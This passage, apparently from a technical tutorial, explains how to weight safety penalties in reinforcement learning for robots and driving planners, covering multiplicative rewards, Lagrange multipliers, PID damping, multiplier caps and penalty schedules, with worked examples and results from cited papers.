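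Hints and outcomes therefore need separate treatment. A hint, such as a bonus for moving the gripper towards the cup, belongs in a potential. An outcome the engineer cares about, such as a broken vase, needs an ordinary penalty that the robot never gets back. Hints written as ordinary rewards can cause problems. One racing paper in Knox and colleagues' review rewarded the car for staying in the middle of the track and reported that it stayed there even when another line was faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, similarly warns that naive reward terms for walking robots can conflict with the behaviour the engineer wants. Among the papers they examined most closely, Knox and colleagues found eight that used hints, and none of the eight had separated them from the true objective.

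### Finding a weight by experiment

When no one can say how much reward a broken vase should subtract, the engineer has to try several weights and look at the resulting policies. It helps to put the penalty terms on a common scale first, for instance by dividing each term by its value in a typical bad event. If one robot's force sensor reports newtons and another's reports kilonewtons, the same weight on a linear penalty penalizes the same force 1,000 times more on the first robot. The weight needed for a given penalty is inversely proportional to the scale of the measurement, or to the square of that scale if the penalty squares the violation.

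Next, the training software should log each term's contribution to the total separately. For the CARLA reward, such a log would show the maximum collision damage contributing 0.00002 to a total of 501. The log can reveal a term that has no influence or one that swamps the rest, but it doesn't identify the right weight, as a sweep over powers of ten for the cup-fetching robot shows:

| Weight on a broken vase | Best policy | Task reward | Vases broken per 100 runs | Penalty as a share of task reward |
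|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | straight across | 0.669 | 30 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | straight across | 0.669 | 30 | 3.7% |
| 1 | going around | 0.547 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 10 | going around | 0.547 | 2 | 27% |
| 100 | not moving | 0 | 0 | – |

The penalty's share is lower at a weight of 1 than at 0.1 because the robot has started to avoid the vase. A small share can therefore mean either that the penalty is too weak or that it is working.

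The last step is to plot the task score against the safety cost, with one point for each trained policy. The combined reward can't be used to compare policies because its meaning changes with the weight. The policies in the table would give three distinct points, and the engineer could choose among them without knowing the weights. Powers of ten are a sensible first spacing for the weights because the usable range may be anywhere. If the behaviour changes abruptly between two neighbouring weights, a second, finer sweep can cover the gap. Real training is noisy, so each weight needs several runs. A sweep with too few points can miss the useful range. The fixed-penalty baselines in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* use only weights of 1 and 1,000, and in the kitchen example a weight of 1,000 would leave the robot parked.

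How sensitive the result is to the weight depends on the form of the penalty. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, used a penalty that squares the violation and swept its weight across several orders of magnitude in a small grid world. Violations fell steadily as the weight rose, and once the policy met the safety limit, further increases hardly affected the main objective. The cost was slower training:

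| Weight | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs until convergence | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

In a second test, where a cart balances a pole, weights from 10 to 200 also gave similar final results, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

This result is encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over to an ordinary fixed penalty. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies to visit as many different states as possible, not to finish a task. Their penalty was also zero whenever a policy stayed within its limit, however large the weight was. The vase penalty has no such limit, so even the careful robot is penalized for its rare breakages, and a large enough weight makes it stay still.

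Squaring the violation in the penalty can leave some violation at any finite weight. Suppose a robot should move at no more than 1 metre per second, and each extra metre per second earns 1 point. With a squared penalty of weight $w$ on the excess speed $x$, the robot maximises $x - wx^2$, and the best excess is $1/(2w)$. That is 0.05 metres per second at a weight of 10 and 0.005 at a weight of 100. With a penalty of $wx$, any weight above 1 removes the excess. *CSPO* (2026) states the general result that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to reproduce the original limit exactly, and that a finite weight is enough only for certain penalties with a kink, under further conditions. The paper adds that large weights can make the gradient noisier and the policy too cautious.

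Some methods adjust the penalty weight during training instead of keeping it fixed. Burnwal and colleagues tested weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a simulated navigation task. The adjustable version reached lower costs than the fixed one, but both were sensitive to their settings.

### Multiplying penalties instead of adding them

With a sum, the engineer has to decide how many metres of progress a second of speeding is worth. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, avoid that conversion by making most penalties a fraction of the progress itself. Their reward for a driving planner is:

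$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in the current step, so a whole route earns at most 100. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor violation:

- **Speeding** lowers the factor from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it.
- **Leaving the centre of the lane** lowers it from 1 to 0 at the lane marking.
- **Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane** sets it to 0.
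- **Being on course for a collision within a second** sets it to 0.5.
- **Uncomfortable driving** lowers it to 0.5 at worst, depending on how many of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning the car exceeds.

Major violations, such as a collision or running a red light, end the episode. $T$ is 1 for those two and 0 for the others.

Suppose the car completes 0.05% of the route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast and on course for a collision. Each violation halves the reward, which falls to 0.0125. The reward for that step can't fall below zero, however many minor violations the car commits, so a policy early in training still earns at least as much by driving as by standing still. If penalties were summed instead, its total for driving could easily be negative. However, multiplication can't penalize a stationary car, because there is no progress for the factors to reduce. In CARLA,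 the collision-course and comfort factors therefore continue to apply for 500 steps after a violation, or 50 seconds of driving.

The engineer still sets the penalties in this reward by hand, but now as fractions of progress. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway along the route earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car test. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty $T$ small so that the policy doesn't lose points for starting to drive while it is still unskilled. With their discount factor of 0.99 and the trained car's average speed of 16 km/h, a crash on one of the 1-kilometre training routes reduces the return by roughly as much as losing 56 metres of progress. $T$ accounts for only 10 of those metres, and lost future progress accounts for the rest.

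Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with a summed one from Roach, an earlier driving planner. The Roach reward adds up scores for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction computed by hand-written rules. They trained with both rewards using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each update. Large mini-batches make it possible to train on many simulators at once. The table shows driving scores in CARLA, which combine route completion with deductions for violations and have a maximum of 100. The ranges are standard deviations over five training runs.

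| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, summed | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, multiplied | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on the summed reward stopped driving on many routes. A car standing still in its lane earns the full reward for position and direction and loses only part of the reward for speed. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches remove the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape this behavior, but their experiment doesn't test this.

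The summed reward also had a loophole at traffic lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there earns the full speed score at every step with no risk of a collision. Some policies learned early in training to wait at a green light until it turned red. Many later stopped waiting but still slowed down when approaching a green light. The CaRL reward closes this loophole because a waiting car completes none of the route.

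At the best mini-batch size for each reward, the scores were 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between training runs. The main argument for multiplication is therefore what larger mini-batches allow. Jaeger and colleagues then trained with 300 million steps of experience and mini-batches of 16,384, and the score reached 64. Roach scored 22 on the same benchmark, but much of the 42-point gap may not come from the reward, because Roach had only 10 million steps, a narrower view of the road and its original training settings. A planner trained by imitation scored 62, and one built from hand-written rules did best with 73, helped by advance information about which dangerous situations it would meet. None of these planners is end-to-end, since they receive the true positions of the road users around them instead of camera images. A policy that also has to learn to interpret images may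 respond differently to the same reward.

On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the CaRL planner scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars followed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to it. Each nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose, so the planners drove aggressively. To counter this, the researchers added a constant bonus to the multiplicative reward for every step without a major violation. The bonus made up 60% of the maximum total reward.

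Jaeger and colleagues then took the scores for speed, comfort and time to collision out of the product and added them to progress, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own scoring formula. The results on nuPlan rose to 93.9 and 93.1, although this version also trained on twice as much data. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same summed reward made driving worse because the policy again got stuck standing still. Cars in nuPlan start each run already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy can't stay parked.

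## Letting a limit on violations set the weight

An engineer who can't say how much reward a broken vase should subtract may still know how many broken vases are too many. A constrained Markov decision process uses that number in place of a weight. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a separate safety cost and a limit $d$ on the average total cost per episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

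As before, $J$ is the expected total task reward. $J_C$ is the expected total cost.

Suppose the limit for the cup-fetching robot is 10 broken vases per hundred runs. Going straight across the table breaks 30 per hundred runs, and going around breaks 2. The best policy under this limit goes straight across in about 29% of runs and around in the rest. It breaks 10 vases per hundred runs and delivers the cup sooner on average than always going around, which has no advantage under this limit because breaking fewer than 10 earns no extra reward.

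### From a limit to a multiplier

The standard way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training looks for the policy that maximises this expression and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises it. If the policy's cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so a policy that violates the limit can't be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where only the task reward counts.

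For any fixed $\lambda$, the part $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. Training the policy is then the same as training it with a fixed penalty of weight $\lambda$. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, quote an earlier paper's warning that finding the right value "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". Most methods therefore adjust $\lambda$ as they go. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a small step downhill gives this update:

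$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and the maximum keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would reward violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation. In the vase example, the two paths are equally good at a price of 0.44. (The earlier threshold was 0.53 because it discounted the breakages.)

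### Why the cost and the multiplier oscillate

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at zero. The policy improves between updates, and the measured cost falls from 60 to 20.

| Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +35 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 45 | +20 | +1.00 | 2.75 |
| 30 | +5 | +0.25 | 3.00 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |

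At a cost of 20 the robot is within its limit, but the multiplier is still as high as it was at a cost of 45. The strong penalty keeps reducing the cost, and task performance suffers. If the cost then settled at 15, the multiplier would need six more updates to reach zero. With little or no penalty left, the policy would go back to taking risks, and the multiplier would have to grow again from a low value.

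The multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. A cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can fall by at most $0.05 \times 25 = 1.25$ per update. A single batch with a cost of 200 raises it by 8.75, and undoing that increase takes seven batches without any violations.

A simplified model shows why the result is a repeating swing. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier that would hold the cost $c$ steady, and suppose the cost falls faster the further the multiplier is above $\lambda^*$:

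$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -k\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(c - d) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d^2c}{dt^2} = -k\eta\,(c - d)$$

The last equation also describes a mass on a frictionless spring. The cost oscillates around the limit forever, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, as the cost falls back through the limit. Real training usually has some damping, so the oscillations may die out, but this can take a long time.

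In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found this quarter-cycle lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. They trace the underlying mathematics to Platt and Barr (1988). Proofs that the method converges don't rule out violations during training. They typically assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many unsafe versions of the policy before the penalty takes full effect.

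The engineer still has to choose the step size and starting multiplier by hand. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that large values of either may lead to low reward and small values to violations.

### Damping the swings

Control engineers have long used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control to damp swings of this kind, for instance in heating systems. The ordinary multiplier update is the integral part alone, since it adds up all past differences between cost and limit. Stooke and colleagues add the other two parts:

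$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_I I_k + K_P\,(c_k - d) + K_D \max(0,\, c_k - c_{k-1})\big)$$

$I_k$ is the running sum of the differences and also can't go below zero. The three gains $K$ set the strength of each part. The proportional part depends only on the latest cost. With $K_I = 0.05$, $K_P = 0.1$ and $K_D = 0$, the four costs in the table give multipliers of 5.25, 4.75, 3.50 and 2.25. The penalty is now strongest at the start and falls along with the cost. In real training, the stronger early penalty would change the later costs too. In the spring model, the proportional part adds a friction term, $-kK_P\,dc/dt$.

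The derivative part raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 and $K_D$ is 0.2, this part adds 2 to the multiplier. It ignores falling costs, so it never works against a decrease. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smooth both new parts and compare each cost with the one from 15 updates earlier.

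They also rescale the objective in two ways. The first divides it by $1+\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)\big)$$

At $\lambda = 3$, the reward has a weight of one quarter and the cost three quarters. Without the division, those weights would be 1 and 3, and the policy could change too much in one update.

The second rescaling multiplies the cost's gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, $\|\nabla J\| / \|\nabla J_C\|$. A multiplier of 1 then always gives reward and cost equal influence on the update. Stooke and colleagues tested this by multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or 10. Training was nearly identical at all three scales with the rescaling, whereas without it, multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing every gain by 10. The units of the cost still matter because the multiplier is computed from the raw difference between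 cost and limit.

### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI researchers released in 2019. The robots range from a simple moving point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They move around an open floor to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Touching a hazard adds to the episode's cost but often doesn't slow the robot down, so the fastest route tends to be unsafe. The customary limit on this cost is 25, or 2.5% of an episode if each unsafe step adds 1. The robots locate hazards with a coarse distance sensor instead of a camera, so the policies don't have to learn to interpret images.

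With the integral part alone, the cost swung up and down or slowly overshot the limit in most of the tasks. Raising the integral gain made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered the reward. At a gain of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which disrupted learning of the task. In a Doggo task with a limit of 50, adding the proportional part removed most of the swings at integral gains above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for gains up to about 0.1.

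Stooke and colleagues also added up all violations of the limit during training. In all four tasks where they did this, the proportional part lowered the total across a wide range of integral gains. In the Doggo task, it produced combinations of high final reward and few violations that the ordinary update didn't reach at any gain. The derivative part removed the remaining overshoot in their examples. The main practical benefit is that the engineer doesn't have to tune the integral gain as precisely.

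However, PID control adds gains that the engineer has to set, as *CSPO* points out, and tuning them seems to get harder with more than one limit. When *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several limits, costs followed their limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, such as with an integral gain of 0.001.

Later work also addresses this lag. *SPPID* (2026) links PID multipliers to the augmented Lagrangian, an older method that adds a penalty on the squared violation. Stooke and colleagues had noted that such a penalty has a similar damping effect. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes estimating the disturbance to the cost in real time and compensating for it, so that the multiplier can adjust before violations accumulate.

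### Computing the multiplier afresh

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, November 2026) proposed dropping the running sum and computing a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. Done naively, this is useless, because the expression to minimise for a given policy, $\lambda(d - c)$, is a straight line in $\lambda$. Its minimum is at zero when the cost is below the limit and at the highest allowed value when the cost is above it.

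Yu and colleagues add two terms that bend the line, so that the best multiplier changes gradually. Between zero and a maximum, it satisfies:

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big)$$

The term $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes that scored well after the penalty. In most of the paper's tests, $\beta$ was 0.1. If every episode has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, then $m$ is also 20 and the multiplier is $0.1 \times (20 + 20 - 25) = 1.5$. When all episodes have the same cost, the penalty begins at 12.5, half the limit, because the two averages then add up to 25. If the best-scoring episodes also have the highest costs, $m$ is higher than the plain average and the penalty begins at a lower average cost.

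This rule does not carry over old violations, but it also has no integral term to remove a lasting one. When every episode has a cost of exactly 25, the multiplier is 2.5. If a task needs a multiplier of 4 to hold the cost steady, the cost would settle at 32.5, above the limit. Yu and colleagues' theory allows for this kind of violation, and they give a bound on its size.

The table compares the new rule with the ordinary update on two simulated walking robots. The limit is 25, and the figures cover all of training.

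| Robot | Rule | Updates above the limit | Average excess cost | Average change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ordinary | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant | New | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | New | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

The multiplier changes about ten times as much per update under the new rule, so a steadier multiplier doesn't explain the improvement. Penalising early doesn't fully explain it either, because a version that also began penalising at half the limit, but didn't adjust for the current average cost, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

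Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark whose policies receive first-person colour images and so are closer to end-to-end robot policies than those in Safety Gym. Of its 18 combinations of task and difficulty, the average cost met the limit in 3 with the ordinary update, in 9 with PID and in all 18 with the new rule. The PID policies never exceeded a limit by more than 5%, though. Policies trained with the new rule also earned more reward than the PID policies in 17 of the 18 combinations. The older methods' results came from archived runs, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

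### What each limit costs in reward

These comparisons show how well a rule keeps cost within a limit, but not how much reward a policy can earn within it. To measure that, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Ten runs per multiplier let them trace the Pareto front of reward against cost for each task. In four tasks a point robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot has a speed limit.

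The same cost limit can be severe in one task and mild in another because the fronts have different shapes. When the point robot moves in a circle, reward falls steeply as the allowed cost drops below about 20, but allowing more than 20 raises reward little. In the button task, reward rises at a fairly constant rate with the allowed cost. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the front is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

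The multiplier needed for a given limit also varied from task to task, so a fixed multiplier that works in one task is a poor guide to the next. It may not even work again in the same task, because results at a single multiplier varied widely between runs. At the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25, the Ant robot's average reward was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both self-adjusting rules averaged above 3,300.

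Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and PID at two limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed-limit tasks. The table shows the number of tasks in which each rule kept its average cost within the limit, and the number in which the rule also had the highest reward among those that met the limit.

| Rule | Met the lower limit | Best at the lower limit | Met the higher limit | Best at the higher limit |
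|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 6 of 8 | 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Ordinary update | 7 of 8 | 5 | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| PID | 3 of 8 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 |

In the goal task, no rule met the higher limit, and two missed it by about half a point. The ordinary update did best at the lower limits and PID at the higher ones, so testing only one limit per task could have made either look better.

Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, so their result is weak evidence of how well the method can perform. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, with no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison. At an integral gain of 0.0001, a cost 10 above the limit raises the multiplier by only 0.001 per update, and a run had about 1,750 updates. In the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID policies ended with an average cost of 27.47,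 perhaps because the multiplier was still rising when training stopped.

### Capping the multiplier

Many implementations cap the multiplier so that a run of bad batches can't push it to extreme values. In the worked example, ten batches with a cost of 200 would raise it by 87.5, and bringing it back down would take 70 updates even with perfect behaviour. A cap of 10 would reduce that to eight updates.

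A cap that is too low makes the limit unreachable. With a cap of 0.4 in the vase example, the penalty never reaches 0.44, the level at which going around becomes worthwhile, so the robot always goes straight across. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) tested caps of 2, 5 and 10. Its method learns from recorded data and repeatedly picks one of a few multipliers between zero and the cap, so it differs from the standard update. The table gives costs as multiples of the limit of 5, and rewards on a normalised scale.

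| Task | Cost, cap 2 | Cost, cap 5 | Cost, cap 10 | Reward, cap 2 | Reward, cap 5 | Reward, cap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneCircle | 13.32 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| CarCircle | 8.07 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| BallCircle | 7.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| AntCircle | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The average cost exceeded the limit in five of the eight tasks tested when the limit was 2, and in none when it was 5 or 10. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 lowered the reward in six tasks, although costs were already well below the limit in most of them. With only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences may be noise.

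The cost can fall abruptly as the multiplier increases. When Chemingui and colleagues trained DroneCircle policies with five fixed multipliers from 0 to 5, the cost was 16.5 times the limit at the second-lowest value, 2.5 times at the third and zero at the fourth. A cap of 5 may not suit other tasks, because the effect of a given multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. It helps to log the multiplier, because if it stays at the cap while the cost is still above the limit, the cap is probably too low.

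### Setting the limit to zero

If the limit $d$ is zero, as seems natural for a serious hazard, the update rule can never lower the multiplier, because the difference between cost and limit is never negative. Every accidental contact during exploration therefore raises the penalty permanently. The theory also usually assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because cost can't be negative.

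Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, trained policies with several methods under a limit of zero violations, on six Safety Gym tasks in which a robot pushes a box past obstacles. With the ordinary multiplier, policies trained with PPO succeeded in 0–3% of episodes, and those trained with TRPO, a related learning algorithm, succeeded in 0–11%. Most of these policies still had some violations, and one had an average cost of 54. On a real robot arm, the TRPO policy caused no violations but never got the box to the goal in ten attempts.

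The tasks are possible without violations. Yang and colleagues' own method, in which a separate planner finds a path around the obstacles, succeeded in 55–88% of simulated episodes with almost no violations, and in eight of ten attempts on the real arm. They attribute the failure of the multiplier methods to unstable training under the strict limit. Without runs at the usual limit of 25, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the limit and how much to the difficulty of pushing. Spoor and colleagues' results on a similar pushing task suggest that the limit matters a lot. The ordinary update earned a reward of 4.38 on that task with a limit of 25, but only 0.59 with a limit of 10.

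A limit of zero can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used a limit of zero in simulations where gravity, friction and other properties changed between episodes. PPO with a multiplier tended to keep its reward high but violated the limit more, while two other constrained methods often gave up much of their reward. Training lasted only 2 million steps, so the multiplier may not have had time to rise far enough.

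### Choosing a limit

The choice of limit should start from the harm a person would accept, expressed in the units of the cost. If nobody can name a figure, the limit can be set relative to a baseline policy, as in SafeVLA, which uses 20% of a baseline's cost. The engineer can then train at several limits around the chosen one and look at the slope of the front. Where the front is flat, a stricter limit barely reduces reward, but where it is steep, someone has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the lost performance. To compare methods, Spoor and colleagues recommend using at least one limit from a steep stretch and one from a flatter stretch, such as 20 and 150 in the circle task.

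The limit used in training may need to be stricter than the one the robot has to meet. In the circle task with a limit of 25, PID's average cost was 23.4, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If the runs follow a bell curve, about 40% ended above the limit. The average would have to be about 14 to bring that down to 5%. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of stricter training limits for this reason but don't test it. An alternative is to train several policies and keep only those that meet the limit in a separate test.

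A policy that meets its limit can still be dangerous, because the limit applies to an average. In Safety Gym, a robot that touches a hazard for 25 steps of every episode has an average cost of 25. So does a robot that touches no hazard in 39 episodes and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth touching one. The multiplier is updated the same way in both cases, so the engineer should also check the worst episodes and the share of episodes above the limit. Discounting the cost also reduces the weight of later violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

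An average can also hide a type of hazard or a type of situation. If a single cost covers both broken vases and nudged plates, the robot can break an extra vase and stay within the limit by nudging fewer plates. Separate limits prevent this, but each needs its own multiplier. With one multiplier and a limit of one broken vase per hundred runs, a robot could still break none on clear tables and ten per hundred on crowded ones, if only a tenth of its training runs had crowded tables. In a home where the table is always crowded, it would break ten times as many vases as the limit allows. Multipliers that vary by state can target dangerous situations, although *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds them more prone to oscillation.

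## Changing the weight during training and from state to state

A Lagrange multiplier changes only in response to the measured cost. An engineer can also raise the weight on a schedule, so that the robot learns its task before the penalties reach full strength, or make the weight depend on how dangerous the current state is.

### Why a full penalty at the start can freeze a robot

A walking robot begins training with random movements. Its legs jerk, its feet slip and it barely moves forward, so it collects most of the penalties and little of the reward. These invented scores per step show the trap:

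| Behaviour | Reward for walking | Penalties | Total, full penalties | Total, penalties at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking well | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Walking well scores best in both cases. But training improves a policy through small changes, and with full penalties the easiest way to raise the score from −0.4 is to move less. Once the robot stands still, almost any small movement lowers its total. With penalties at a tenth, flailing scores higher than standing still, and the robot can improve from there. If the penalties later rise to full strength, the schedule doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes training more likely to find that policy.

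*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this failure in a four-legged robot, which could learn to ignore its speed command and stand still. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of it in another four-legged robot, staying in place (main text) and learning to fall (supplement). Falling can increase the robot's total reward because the episode ends, and the penalties stop, when its body drops below 28 centimetres.

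Keeping penalties weak early in training doesn't always stop a robot from standing still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its task reward only at the end of the episode but incurs penalties throughout, with larger ones while it walks. Discounting therefore favours walking later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for a walk that starts at step 200 count for only 13% as much as those for the same walk started at once. Because waiting is part of the best policy under this reward, the researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

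### Adding safety after the task

The simplest schedule leaves the safety term out for a fixed period and then switches it on. Wei and Wang (2024), in *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, do this in a supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}} & \text{first five epochs}\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}} + (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

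An epoch is one pass through the training data. The network predicts paths for a self-driving car and its neighbours but doesn't control the car. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}}$ measures how well it recognises manoeuvres such as turning or braking. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$ is built from the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, taken at the most dangerous moment of each path. The model's errors were at least 28.9% lower than those of competing models in normal scenes and 26.5% lower in accident scenes. Those comparisons cover the whole model, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the delay.

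A safety term can also be introduced too late. In imitation learning, it may have almost nothing left to penalise once the network has learned to copy careful drivers, as was expected of the collision loss in ChauffeurNet.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because a policy trained on the task alone may have settled on a dangerous behavior. Suppose the weight on the cup-fetching robot's vase penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1 over training. Going around the table becomes the better path at a weight of 0.53. If the policy always reaches straight across by then, it never tries going around and can't learn that this path now scores higher. Its actions therefore need some randomness for as long as the weights are changing. Kumar and colleagues enforce a minimum amount of randomness throughout training.

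### Raising penalties gradually

Engineers who train walking robots usually raise the penalties bit by bit. The Solo12 reward is $r_{\text{vel}} - k\,r_{\text{pen}}$, where $r_{\text{vel}}$ rewards following the speed command, $r_{\text{pen}}$ is the sum of the penalties, and $k$ rises linearly from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues multiply eight of their ten reward terms, including those for hard footfalls and slipping feet, by a factor that follows a curve:

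$$k_0 = 0.03, \qquad k_{t+1} = k_t^{\,0.997}$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger. The factor reaches 0.07 after 100 training iterations, 0.5 after about 540 and 0.99 after about 1,950. The penalties are therefore close to full strength for the last 87% of the 15,000 training iterations.

A fixed timetable changes the weight whether or not the robot has learned anything. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to place their feet on chosen contact points, bases its schedule on performance instead. The robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages in an episode and down a level if it completes fewer than five. The penalties for wrong or broken contacts start at zero and grow in proportion to 0.25 times the level. Past a certain level, the robot also receives a penalty for moving a foot faster than 1.75 metres per second while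 walking, or 0.5 while manipulating something. Because levels can go down, a robot that starts to fail under the stronger penalties gets weaker ones again.

Support for these schedules comes mainly from engineers' reports of what worked. Kumar and colleagues show a training curve but no success rate for a robot trained with full penalties from the start. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports that raising penalties linearly from zero makes training less sensitive to their exact weights. One set of weights worked for all of about a thousand simulated robot designs, although the researchers adjusted four of the weights for the humanoids to improve their gait. This is useful evidence that weights can be easy to tune when a schedule is used, but it doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

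Most of these penalties also concern smooth and efficient movement more than harm to people or objects, and the robot in *RMA* walks without a camera. A schedule also doesn't remove the work of writing the penalties. The *RMA* and Solo12 papers both credit the idea to *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019). In that work, designing and tuning the costs for walking took about two days. The costs for getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because hazards such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts were difficult to express as a cost.

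### Tightening a limit and relaxing a demonstration penalty

With a constrained method, the engineer can schedule the limit instead of the weight. A linear schedule starts at a loose limit $d_0$ and reaches the final limit $d$ after $K$ updates:

$$d_k = d + (d_0 - d)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

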